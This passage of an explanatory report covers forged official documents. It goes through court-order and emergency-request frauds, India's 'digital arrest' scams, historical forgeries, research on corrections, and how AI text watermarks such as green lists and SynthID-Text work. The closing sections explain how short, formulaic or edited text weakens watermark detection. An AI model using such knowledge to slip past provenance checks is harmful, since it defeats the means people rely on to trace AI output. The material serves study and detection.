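An order also imposes a duty and a deadline, usually with a penalty attached. A reader can put off deciding whether to believe a supposed leak, but ignoring an order is itself a decision. The forger can therefore succeed by making the reader afraid to ignore the order, even if she doubts it. A woman who thinks a warrant for her arrest is 80 per cent likely to be fake may still obey it, because she could go to prison if it is real. The formality experiments showed that formal letters get more responses even when they threaten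 nothing, and a threat probably adds to that.

### County court papers for a social network

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT account that the company banned and linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked the chatbot to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", which were campaigns against critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. The user once quoted a security official as saying that operators had forged papers from a US county court and presented them to a social media platform in the hope of a takedown. The official added that the operators had not completed the attempt, but that it showed potential. Lyngaas reported in CNN's *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that they wanted the platform to remove a Chinese dissident's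 account.

The evidence for this is indirect, because OpenAI had only the user's account of what an official said other people had done. OpenAI named neither the platform nor the county. It did match some of the user's other stories to real events. For example, the user described a false obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and one had spread online in August 2023. OpenAI did not say that any AI model had made the court papers, though the user suggested that some false complaints to platforms came with AI-generated screenshots as "evidence".

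The operators had good reason to try a forged court order, because their posts drew little response. In one update the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (about 0.3 per cent) got over 300 shares or comments. A single employee who believed a court order could do more to silence a dissident than all those posts. Before ChatGPT existed, people were already sending forged court orders to Google to get unflattering pages removed from its search results, as the American law professor Eugene Volokh has documented.

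### Lawyers for people who have already lost money

OpenAI's report also covers a fraud that it calls "False Witness", very likely run from Cambodia. The scammers targeted people who had already lost money to another fraud and offered to recover it. They invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and set up a website that imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Clicking "file a complaint" on the site opened a Telegram chat with the scammers. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all the money, then asked for deposits, consultation fees and a 15 per cent "service fee".

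The scammers in this case undoubtedly used OpenAI's models to make false lawyers' registration records and a New York State Bar Association membership card. They also produced confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking outside help. These agreements seem to me the cleverest of the papers because they stop victims from checking the others.

The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes in the style of a lawyer. A bar card was never hard to fake, but keeping up a conversation in a lawyer's English for several weeks used to require someone who could write it. The scammers' messages suggest that they took thousands of dollars from individual victims, but OpenAI could not verify this.

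### Emergency data requests

Forged orders can also fool companies. American police who want to identify the person behind an online account normally send the company that runs it a warrant or a subpoena, and its staff review the papers before they answer. But US law says a company may hand over data without any court papers if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. To get data this way, the police send an emergency data request, in which an officer attests to the danger.

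Emergency requests are fast because no judge is involved, which also means a forger has less to fake. Krebs on Security (2024), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that an employee who receives one must weigh the risk that someone will die if they refuse against the risk of giving a customer's details to a criminal. Verizon received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023, or about 200 a day. It provided records in response to roughly 90 per cent of law enforcement demands.

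In November 2024 the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies that criminals were probably using hacked government email accounts to send fake emergency requests for data. One seller on a criminal forum claimed to control government addresses from more than 25 countries. Another offered real stolen subpoenas, and a third taught the method for $100. According to Krebs on Security, American prosecutors in 2023 charged two men with hacking a Drug Enforcement Administration portal, and alleged that they belonged to a group that used false emergency requests to get data for threatening and extorting people.

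Hacked police mailboxes seem to be scarcer than forged documents. One seller charged $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request and promised a refund if it failed. Others sold only the hacked mailbox and left the buyer to forge any documents. A forger can make a two-page document for a few hundred dollars without AI, so much of the higher price presumably pays for the mailbox and the seller's experience. Language models make the document cheaper, but they don't provide access to a police officer's email account.

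The FBI advised companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, and for legal codes that don't belong to the country making the request, such as a foreign police force quoting the US Code. Checking the legal code was sensible in 2024, but a language model can now find the right statute for almost any country. PayPal turned down one forged request that already had a case number and a legal code. The request was supposedly about child trafficking and made under a treaty on legal assistance between governments.

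By late 2024, 60 companies were sending all law enforcement requests through Kodex, a company founded by the former FBI agent Matt Donahue. Officers must register, and Kodex rates them on their history of valid requests. It also pools what its clients learn, so a false request sent to one company can help the others spot similar ones. In one year, Kodex processed 1,597 emergency requests, of which 485, or 30 per cent, failed a second check. Some of those may have come from genuine officers who never answered the check, but the figure still suggests that skipping it is risky.

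Donahue also described a slower trick that worries prospective clients. In his hypothetical example, a forger first asks a company to freeze an account, which seems harmless because nobody has to hand over data or money. Weeks later the forger returns with an order to transfer the funds, and by then the employee thinks of him as a colleague.

### Digital arrest

India has had the largest documented wave of fraud using forged court orders. In a "digital arrest", a procedure that does not exist in Indian law, callers posing as police or judges tell victims they are under investigation and must stay on a video call until they pay.

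In September 2025 an elderly couple lost 10.55 million rupees to callers who showed them forged Supreme Court orders on WhatsApp and by video. The couple then wrote to the Supreme Court of India, and the order that opened the resulting case, *In Re* (2025), lists the papers the callers used. They included a "Freeze Order" with a reference number, supposedly issued under a real law on money laundering, an "Arrest Order" with the stamps of an enforcement officer and a court, and a "Surveillance Order" with forged judicial signatures.

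The Indian fact-checking site BOOM interviewed the couple. The callers knew when the husband went out for milk and which rickshaw driver he had spoken to, and they threatened the couple's granddaughter. One of the forged orders carried the name of a real Supreme Court judge. The couple got free on 16 September with their daughter's help. They think the callers contacted her after realising there was no more money to get.

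The next table combines figures from India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Combating Digital Arrest, Blackmail, and Cyber Impersonation of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) with later ones from Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026). The figures cover digital arrests and related crimes that victims reported to the national cybercrime portal. A crore is ten million, so the losses in 2024 were about 19 billion rupees, or $230 million. The averages were calculated from these figures.

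| Period | Complaints | Losses (crore rupees) | Average per complaint (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | 91 | 23,000 |
| 2023 | 60,676 | 339 | 56,000 |
| 2024 | 123,672 | 1,936 | 157,000 |
| January and February 2025 | 17,718 | 210 | 119,000 |
| January to August 2026 | 21,928 | 647 | 295,000 |

Complaints have fallen sharply since 2024, but the average loss has nearly doubled. The fraudsters may be choosing richer victims, or people with small losses may have stopped reporting them. Much larger totals also circulate, such as the 52,000 crore quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Industry And Academia Champion Supreme Court Labelling Digital Fraud As 'Robbery'*, but that figure covers all cyber fraud from April 2021 to November 2025.

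The Supreme Court of India said it was "aghast" at the forgery of its own orders, and in December 2025 it put the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the federal investigating agency, in charge of digital arrest cases. It also allowed the police to freeze suspect bank accounts and criticised phone companies for issuing SIM cards carelessly. By February 2026, according to a further Supreme Court order, the CBI had set a threshold of 10 crore rupees for the cases it would take, about ten times what the elderly couple had lost.

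Another order, on 4 August, told the central bank to adopt rules for temporary holds on suspicious accounts and to introduce a delay on some transactions, according to SCC Online's *From RBI SOPs to a Call “Kill Switch”*. By then a scheme for returning stolen money had paid back 18 crore in 36,290 cases, less than 1 per cent of what victims of digital arrest lost in 2024 alone. In October the judges said that banks must compensate customers when the bank's own lack of care had led to the loss. The central bank was to issue new rules by 30 November, according to The Hitavada's *Banks must compensate digital fraud victims if due diligence fails* (2026).

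The court's intervention can explain only part of the fall in complaints. SCC Online gives 58,239 complaints for 2025, which leaves about 40,500 for March to December. At the January and February rate, there would have been about 66,000 between March and mid-October, when the court took up the case, so the decline must have started before then. The government had already run a publicity campaign, blocked more than 83,000 WhatsApp accounts and begun to stop foreign calls that displayed Indian numbers. Any of these could have helped. The decline seems to have stalled in 2026, at roughly 2,700 complaints a month in the first half of the year and 2,800 a month in July and August.

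Nearly all of these measures concern bank accounts, phones and SIM cards, which makes sense because fraudsters can replace a forged order in minutes but need a bank account to receive the money. The three Supreme Court orders from October to February mention AI only as something banks could use to find the accounts, and do not say that anyone used it to forge the papers.

### A police report in Romania

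False notices also go to the general public. After protests in Romania on 24 January 2026, a fake police report spread on social media. It misrepresented the event but, unlike a fake arrest warrant, did not order anyone to do anything. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Police Document Spreads Misinformation in Romania*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the authorities identified the report as a fake generated and altered with AI. The entry, whose summary is labelled "AI generated", mentions errors and inconsistencies in the document but does not explain how anyone knew that AI was involved.

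The evidence of AI use is much better for the bar card in "False Witness", because OpenAI could see its own model making it. No comparable evidence shows that AI was used for the Indian orders, the county court papers or the FBI's examples, and people could have made all of them with ordinary software.

### Calling back

The right way to check these papers is to contact the supposed issuer using details found somewhere other than the paper itself. Security staff know this as call-back verification. A platform's lawyer who receives a county court order can find the court's number independently, ring the clerk and read out the case number. The clerk can look it up and has no reason to disown a real order.

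Calling the court on its real number works as well against a perfect forgery as against a clumsy one, because the forger doesn't control the court's phone line. Better AI models therefore do little to weaken this check. It also defeats a scammer who fakes the caller ID, since calling the displayed number back reaches its real owner.

Calling back costs time, which matters in an emergency. Let *p* be the share of requests that are forged and *c* the chance that a call exposes a forgery. Let *L* be the harm done by obeying a forged request and *D* the harm done by delaying a genuine one. A call is worth making if

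*c* × *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

If one request in 100 is forged and a call exposes nine forgeries in ten, the company should call when obeying a forgery would do more than 110 times as much harm as the delay. Delaying an order to delete an account by a day does almost no harm, so the company should nearly always call. When a kidnapped child may be in danger, the harm from delay, *D*, could be the child's death, and a company might reasonably answer before calling. The formula leaves out deterrence, which is another reason to call, because forgers will prefer companies that don't.

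The value of *c* depends on which channel the company uses to check the request. The FBI recommends contacting both "the sender and originating authority" when a request looks suspicious. If the forger has hacked an officer's mailbox, a reply to the sender goes to the forger, who will confirm the request. Contacting the originating authority then helps only if the company finds the police station's number for itself and somebody there knows about the case. A small force may have nobody who can answer overnight.

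Forgers can also set up fake websites that mislead people looking for a number to call. "False Witness" included an imitation FBI site, and the Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam reported that the CBI found a fake Supreme Court website in June 2026. Someone who ignored the number on a forged order and looked up the court could have landed on the forger's own page. It is safer to call a number saved before the order arrived. Courts could also sign their orders digitally, which would let a company check the file without calling anyone.

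Telling people to check does little good once they are afraid to hang up, and those are the people who most need to check. The elderly couple could have rung a lawyer or their daughter at any time in those two weeks, but the callers watched them and had convinced them that they were under arrest. The Supreme Court has asked officials to study a time-based "kill switch" for audio and video calls, which might at least interrupt the caller's control. A delay on large transfers seems more promising to me, because it gives a relative or a bank clerk time to make the call that the victim is too afraid to make.

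## How forged documents are exposed

Calling the supposed issuer is a good way to check a court order, but it is less conclusive for a leaked document, and for an old document there may be no one left to call. In those cases, investigators examine the wording, the factual claims, the physical document and its history. A forger with a language model can prepare for some of these checks but can do almost nothing about others.

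### Words from the wrong century

Lorenzo Valla examined the Donation of Constantine more than eleven centuries after its supposed date. In the document, the emperor, newly baptised and cured of leprosy, gives Pope Sylvester his palace, his crown and control of Rome, Italy and the western provinces. At least ten later popes cited it to support their authority.

Valla's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*, written in 1440 and translated by Christopher Coleman in 1922, goes through the text almost phrase by phrase. The forger listed "satraps" among the emperor's advisers, but Valla could not remember reading of a single Roman satrap. The forger also described a gold diadem, but Valla understood a diadem to be a band of cloth. Worst of all, the forger made a chronological error that readers can spot without knowing Latin. He ranked Constantinople among the great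 sees of the Church, then near the end had the emperor announce that he would build a city at Byzantium and name it after himself.

Valla also considered what other evidence a real gift would have left. A pope who ruled the West would have appointed governors, fought wars and issued coins, and somebody would have recorded how he lost power. Valla owned many coins of Constantine and later emperors but had never heard of one from a pope of that time. The historian Eutropius, who lived under Constantine's sons, did not mention the gift.

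Valla made mistakes of his own, such as citing as evidence a letter from Pope Melchiades that later scholars recognised as another forgery. It came from the same ninth-century collection that had made the Donation widely known. He also wasn't neutral, since he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting Pope Eugenius IV over Italian territory. But his motive matters little, because anyone with the same books could repeat his checks. Coleman adds that Nicholas of Cusa had done part of the same work about seven years earlier, and in some respects had done it better.

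The odd vocabulary later helped scholars date the forgery. Several of the words, including "satraps" for Roman officials, match the usage of the papal chancery under Paul I, pope from 757 to 767.

Language models weaken this check more than they weaken most others. A model asked for a 1990s memo will usually choose words that people used in the 1990s, and the forger can ask a second model to look for anachronisms. Investigators also have better tools than Valla, who had to rely on his memory of what he had read. A historian can now search millions of digitised pages for the earliest use of a phrase. This helps most with forgeries that claim to be old, because a document with a recent date is unlikely to contain anachronistic words.

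### Facts that anyone can look up

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about a supposed agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. One included the purportedly verbatim text of a contract for 500 tons. American officials obtained the papers behind these reports on 9 October 2002, when an Italian journalist took a set to the US embassy in Rome. The United States did not give them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, until February 2003, according to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003).

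The inspectors reportedly saw within a few hours that the papers were false. On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they were "not authentic". According to his statement, the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the inspectors compared the papers' form, format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. Some of the errors could be spotted without this comparison. The table's details about the two signatures come from unnamed sources who spoke to CNN (2003).

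| In the papers | The error | What a checker needed |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000" | That day was a Friday | A calendar |
| The foreign minister's signature on a letter dated October 2000 | He had left the post 14 years earlier | A list of ministers |
| The law that authorised the sale | It was out of date | Niger's statutes |
| The president's signature | It looked "childlike" and clearly was not his | A genuine signature |
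| The notepaper of a 1980s military government | That government had gone by 2000 | Recent official letters |

The claim had spread so far because, for most of a year, officials circulated reports about the papers rather than the papers themselves, and an analyst cannot spot a bad signature in a summary. The reports also came from an allied service, which made them more credible. The effect was much like laundering, whether or not anyone in that service intended it. The story also fitted a real visit to Niger by an Iraqi official in February 1999, which Iraq told the inspectors might have given rise to the reports.

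Hardly anyone at the CIA looked at the papers, even after they arrived in Rome. The CIA officers who received them from the State Department kept no copies, because the embassy had already sent a set to Washington. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence* recounts that State Department analysts doubted the papers' authenticity that same month. But the CIA's weapons analysts did not ask for copies until months later. When the most senior US military officer asked in January 2003 what evidence there was that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, the CIA mentioned the uranium but not the doubts. On 28 January President George W. Bush, citing the British government, told Congress that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

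The CIA accepted the inspectors' finding on 11 March. It withdrew its three reports in early April, about two weeks after the invasion of Iraq began.

Exposing the contract as a forgery removed it as evidence of a deal, but did not settle whether Iraq had ever tried to buy uranium. The British government said its claim rested on other intelligence. An official review in 2004 judged the claim well founded and noted that Britain did not have the forged papers when it made its assessment. The same year, an IAEA spokesman said the agency had received nothing that appeared to rest on anything other than the forged papers.

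A current model would avoid the wrong weekday and could probably find the right minister. It could also list every name, date and law in a document for an investigator and look them all up in minutes. The forger has the advantage here, because he can run the same checks before publishing and correct whatever fails. But he can't check against facts he has no access to, such as those in the genuine correspondence that the inspectors got from Niger. Faster checking would not by itself have helped the American agencies in 2002, because a model could have spotted the wrong weekday for the CIA only if somebody had given it the papers.

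### Paper, ink and handwriting

On 25 April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* presented what it said were Adolf Hitler's diaries. It had paid 9.3 million marks, about $3.7 million, for some sixty volumes. Konrad Kujau, a petty criminal who dealt in Nazi memorabilia, had forged them.

*Stern* had asked handwriting experts to compare a few sample pages with Hitler's writing, and they found a match. But some of the papers they used for comparison came from the collection of the *Stern* reporter who had obtained the diaries. Kujau had forged those papers too, so the experts were partly comparing his handwriting with his own.

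The British historian Hugh Trevor-Roper authenticated the forged Hitler diaries for *The Sunday Times*. The quantity of material impressed him, and *Stern* had wrongly assured him that tests had confirmed the age of the paper. He had changed his mind by the time *Stern* held its press conference.

Proper tests of the materials quickly ended the argument over the diaries. The paper contained a whitener that manufacturers did not use until the 1950s, a binding contained polyester, and the condition of the ink showed that it was recent. On 6 May, eleven days after the press conference, West Germany's federal archives announced that the diaries were forgeries. Julius Grant, a British forensic scientist, also confirmed this within a week.

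Chemical tests still work on paper documents, because AI can't make paper from the 1940s. But most forged memos now never exist on paper, and chemists can't test a document if the forger provides only a photograph of it.

Handwriting is different because image models can imitate it, and they only need to produce a picture. Investigators can use software to compare a page with thousands of samples, but this would not have exposed the forgery at *Stern*. Kujau had also forged samples used for comparison, so the software would have matched his writing to his own, as the experts did. As more AI-made pages enter online collections, investigators will have to check more carefully where their samples come from.

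### A typeface on a photocopy

On 8 September 2004, two months before a presidential election, the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* showed four memos about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard. The memos, supposedly from the files of Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian, Bush's commander in the early 1970s, hinted that Bush had neglected his duties. CBS had only copies, so nobody could test the paper or ink. It posted scans on its website, and within hours people were arguing about the typography.

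*The CBS Killian Memos*, a page from Southern Methodist University's physics department, sets out the case that the memos were forged. Peter Tytell, a typewriter expert, identified the typeface as Times New Roman, which no typewriter of the 1970s had. Killian's secretary had used an Olympia manual typewriter. The blogger Charles Johnson retyped one memo in Microsoft Word with the default settings, and the result matched the CBS scan in letter shapes and spacing.

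Much of the dispute concerned a small raised "th", as in "111th". A genuine Guard document also had one, so some typewriters of the time could produce it. Tytell recognised the genuine "th" as coming from an Olympia typewriter and found that the one in the memos was different. He conceded that comparing typestyles was "to some extent a subjective call" because copying and downloading had damaged the memos. Johnson's match is harder to explain away, because a typist in 1973 would have had to reproduce by chance the spacing of a program that did not yet exist.

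CBS appointed a panel under Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, and Louis Boccardi, a former head of the Associated Press. The panel found that CBS had rushed the story to air and then defended it blindly. According to CBS News, the panel concluded that the defence became "more rigid and emphatic" once people raised serious questions. On 10 September, the day Tytell explained his doubts to a CBS producer, the president of CBS News ordered a review of the document examiners' opinions and the confidential sources, but nobody carried it out at the time.

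The panel described Tytell's reasoning in an appendix but did not decide whether the memos were forged. Critics on both sides objected. The Washington Examiner's *The CBS Whitewash* asked why the panel had disregarded Joseph Newcomer, an expert on computer typesetting who had called the memos "modern forgeries". James Goodale, a media lawyer, thought the report was less than fully credible because it left the main question open. He argued that the broadcast was substantially true anyway.

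The panel did not need to answer that question to show that CBS should not have used the memos. Bill Burkett, the former Guardsman who supplied them, strongly disliked Bush. He first lied about where he got them, then said they came from a person he would not name. Without a reliable account of their origin, CBS had no good reason to trust them. The typography makes forgery by far the most likely explanation.

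A forger today could ask a model which machines an American military office used in 1973 and choose a suitable font, so Tytell's clue would be easy to remove. But image models may leave a new clue in the flaws of repeated letters. A typewriter prints every "e" with the same piece of metal, so the same flaws recur, whereas a model that draws the whole page may vary the flaws from one "e" to the next. Software can measure every "e" in seconds if the copy is sharp enough, but the forger can blur the copy to prevent this.

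### Searching the official release

The US government began publishing files on unidentified flying objects on 8 May 2026. Five days later, an X account posted a memo about an "unidentified humanoid" and said the Pentagon had released it. The memo was dated 14 January 1994 and headed "Department of War".

Payne (2026), in *Memo About 'Unidentified Humanoid' Is NOT Real Department Of War Document*, searched the official site for incidents in 1994 and found only a report by pilots who had seen something over Kazakhstan on 27 January. This was strong but not quite conclusive evidence that the memo was fake, because a search can miss a badly scanned page and the government had only begun to release its files. The memo's heading, which uses the name "Department of War", makes the case much stronger. In 1994 the department had been called the Department of Defense for over forty years, and the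 older name did not return until 2025.

Payne suspected that the memo was made with AI because its yellowed edges and typewriter-style lettering are common in digital art that imitates old secret papers. He acknowledged that a page of text gives too little visual information to be sure. The verdict that the memo is false does not depend on whether AI was used.

The search was useful only because the poster had claimed the memo came from a specific release, instead of calling it a leak. Even finding the memo there would not have proved it genuine, since the Justice Department's files contained a forged Epstein letter.

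Checking whether a memo is on the Pentagon's website will still work as AI models improve, because better models don't help a forger put it there. Models can also speed up the check by letting investigators search a large release by meaning as well as by exact words, though investigators still need to open the file to confirm that the model didn't invent the result. Digital signatures on the released files would let readers verify a copy without searching the release.

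### Twenty years of the Protocols, and a century more

The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* are supposed minutes of meetings at which Jewish leaders plan to rule the world. A Russian newspaper first published them in 1903, and translations spread widely after the Russian Revolution. In May 1920 *The Times* of London seriously considered whether they might be genuine.

In August 1921 Philip Graves, the Constantinople correspondent of *The Times*, showed that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* were forged. A Russian émigré had given him an old French book that turned out to be Maurice Joly's *Dialogue in Hell Between Machiavelli and Montesquieu*, an 1864 satire on Napoleon III that had nothing to do with Jews. Graves printed passages from the two works side by side. The historian Norman Cohn later counted more than 160 borrowed passages, making up about two-fifths of the text of the *Protocols*.

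Graves depended on someone happening to own Joly's book. Text-matching software would now find the book quickly if a library had digitised it, and a language model could recognise passages the forger had reworded. But a forger who uses a language model doesn't need to copy from a book, so there may be no original to find.

The *Protocols* kept their believers even though few forgeries have been exposed so completely. Some believers stopped caring where the text came from. Henry Ford, whose newspaper promoted it in the United States, had said a few months before Graves's articles that the *Protocols* "fit in with what is going on", and he did not apologise until 1927. Joseph Goebbels wrote in his diary in 1924 that he thought the *Protocols* were a forgery but believed in their inner truth.

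Hitler argued in *Mein Kampf* that a liberal newspaper's insistence that the *Protocols* were forged was the best proof that they were authentic. By Bayes's rule, the newspaper's claim is evidence of authenticity only if the newspaper is more likely to call a document forged when it is genuine than when it is not. Anyone who assumes this will think the document more likely to be real after every refutation, so exposing it to them is impossible. A Swiss court found in 1935 that the *Protocols* were forged, but the ruling had no visible effect on such people, and Hamas cited the *Protocols* in its 1988 charter.

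### What a correction changes

Most people don't react like the believers who hold out for decades. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one explained that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint and gas when asked, for example, why there had been so much smoke. Psychologists call this continued influence. Readers did it less often if the correction came with another cause, such as arson.

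It suggests a fact-checker should explain where a forgery came from as well as declare it false. Graves did this, and so did Malashenko when she traced the Burnham letter to a satire account.

Experiments suggest that corrections usually reduce false beliefs, though researchers feared for some years that they could strengthen them. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe in them. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for this "backfire effect" on 52 issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and found no correction that produced it. In later experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, Porter and Wood found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were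 still detectable more than two weeks later.

Corrections usually fix the false belief, but they do less to repair the reputation of the person a forger attacks. Emily Thorson gave people false information about an invented political candidate and corrected it immediately. They accepted the correction but still liked the candidate less than people who had never seen the claim. A minister who proves that a scandalous memo is forged may likewise be less liked afterwards.

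Many people may still believe a forgery after it is exposed, even if they are a small share of those it fooled. If ten million people believe it and 95 per cent of them change their minds after learning it is fake, half a million still believe it. They are likely to be those who cared most about the subject, and they can find one another online.

AI may help to reach some people who treat every denial as proof that a forged document is real. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their own choosing by about 20 per cent on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. The model could respond to each person's own reasons, which a newspaper article cannot do. But the participants had signed up for a study and read the replies, and people who treat denials as proof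 might not start the conversation.

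## Watermarks, content credentials and detectors for AI output

Investigators caught most earlier forgers through mistakes, such as a wrong weekday or an impossible typeface. AI companies now also build tools that mark their output, which gives investigators something to look for even if the forger gets every fact right.

### A memo about iPhones

On 17 November 2026, the day of an Apple outage, an X user posted a picture of a memo from the Chicago office of Homeland Security Investigations, part of the US Department of Homeland Security. The memo warned staff that the iOS 27 update made iPhones and iPads record nearby conversations and send transcripts to Apple for advertising, and explained which setting to turn off.

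For Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo On Apple iOS 27* (2026), Malashenko ran the picture through four online tools. Pangram rated it very likely to be AI-generated, Sightengine gave a 98 per cent likelihood that it contained AI, and ZeroGPT gave it a 1 per cent chance of being authentic. The fourth tool checks for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed and OpenAI also puts in its images. It reported that the picture "was made or edited with OpenAI".

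Lead Stories concluded that the memo was not authentic. Neither the department nor Apple had replied by then, so the conclusion was based entirely on the four tools. Their results are good evidence that AI made or edited the image, but weaker evidence that the memo is fake. An employee could photograph a real memo and ask ChatGPT to straighten the page or remove a name, and the result would carry the same watermark. The other three tools might flag it too, since Vinogradov found that even a small AI edit can alter the texture of a whole document.

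A real office can circulate a mistaken warning, so the memo's odd claim about Apple doesn't settle the question either. Forgery is still the more likely explanation, but judging how much more likely requires knowing what each kind of mark records.

### Counting green words

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it then draws one at random. A text watermark makes that draw depend partly on a secret key. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes the best-known early method, a four-step procedure that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023.

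1. Before each token, the software combines the key with the last few tokens to produce a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
2. It uses that number to split the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. It raises the probabilities of the green tokens and draws the next token. Red tokens remain possible, so the model can still write "the" when it needs to.
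4. Later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the lists for each position and counts the green tokens. It does not need the model.

A person without the key picks green tokens only by chance. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary and the text has *T* tokens, of which *g* are green, the test is

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what is expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, about 50 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, then *z* = 30/6.1, or about 4.9.

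Under the usual normal approximation, an unmarked text would score that high about once in two million times. The exact binomial calculation gives about once in 450,000, because the approximation is poor so far from the average. Both figures make chance a bad explanation for the score. Puccetti gives an example with a cutoff of 4 and, judging by the scores, half the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text with 51 green tokens out of 91 scores 1.15, and a marked one with 72 out of 100 scores 4.4.

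The score grows with the square root of the text's length. If the first text were only 50 tokens long, with the same 40 per cent of green tokens, *z* would be 2.4, and a cautious detector would not flag it.

### The method Claude uses

According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. This method only changes where the randomness comes from, whereas a green-list method raises the probabilities of a favoured list of tokens. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* instead attributes a green-list method to Claude. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* also inferred one, though it labelled this as speculation.

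SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. In a version with three rounds, the software first draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. If the sentence so far is "The weather today was cold and", the candidates might be five copies of "grey", two of "overcast" and one of "gloomy". The software uses the key and the preceding words to give each word a score of 0 or 1 for each round, such as 1, 0, 1 for "grey". In each round, it pairs the candidates and keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, breaking ties at random. The candidate left after the third round becomes the next word in the text.

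A detector with the key recalculates the scores of the words in a text. The scores average about one half in unmarked text and more in marked text. The marked average is higher because, when two different words compete in the first round, the winner has a score of 0 for that round only if both words do, which happens one time in four.

The scores change with the preceding words, so across many sentences "grey" appears as often as it would without the watermark. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random to the players, but someone who knows pi can check them afterwards. When Google DeepMind tried the method on part of Gemini's traffic, there was no statistically significant difference in users' ratings. Puccetti describes SynthID as several red and green lists used at once, which fits the scoring but hides the fact that SynthID,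 unlike the older method, preserves how often each word appears overall.

### Why a short memo carries a weak mark

Both methods work only where the model has a choice between words. If the model gives one token a probability of 99 per cent, all eight candidates in the tournament will be that token 92 per cent of the time (0.99⁸), and the key then can't affect the result. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the only right next word is "Mathematica".

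Official prose contains many such passages. The department's full name, the title of an Act, a section number and "failure to comply may result in" leave little choice of words. Suppose that 150 of the 200 tokens in a green-list text are forced and are green by chance, a quarter of the time. The other 50 are green 40 per cent of the time, as before. The expected total is 57.5 green tokens, and *z* falls from 4.9 to 1.2. Restoring *z* to 4.9 with the same mixture of forced and free words would require a memo sixteen times as long, or 3,200 tokens.

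OpenAI's results also depend on length and subject. The detector for its text watermark, textGrain, found the mark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages about psychology and 95 per cent of 400-token ones, with a target false positive rate of 1 per cent. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The iPhone memo has about 160 words, or a little over 200 tokens, many of them in headings and menu names.

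The drop in Rijo's title is steep partly because each score depends on a token and those before it, so changing one token alters several scores. If each score depended on five consecutive tokens and someone changed a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24 per cent of the scores (0.75⁵) would stay the same. OpenAI's detector may use a different number of tokens, but the effect would be similar.

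Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied texts that are both edited and predictable. In their model, a text has *n* tokens, and editing has left the mark on a share *n*⁻ᵖ of them. The model's uncertainty about each token, which is 1 minus the probability of the likeliest one, is *n*⁻ᑫ. As texts get longer, and in the simplest version of textGrain, detection is possible only if

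*p* + *q* < 1/2

An older method that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022 has an easier condition to meet, 2*p* + *q* < 1.

Under these conditions, about half the marked tokens in a 1,000-token text with 6 per cent uncertainty (*q* = 0.4) must survive with textGrain, but only about an eighth with Aaronson's method. These shares are only rough, because the formulas describe very long texts and ignore constant factors. To reduce repetitive answers, textGrain leaves some of the model's randomness outside the key's control. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that a different design could do this and still be detectable in cases where textGrain is not.

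### Marks in pictures and files

A forged memo usually reaches the public as a picture, and a text watermark is no use if an image model drew the words as pixels. Image watermarks are small changes spread across the whole picture. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten schemes. One of them, VideoSeal, uses one trained network to hide a string of bits in an image and another to read it back. The detector then counts how many bits match the key.

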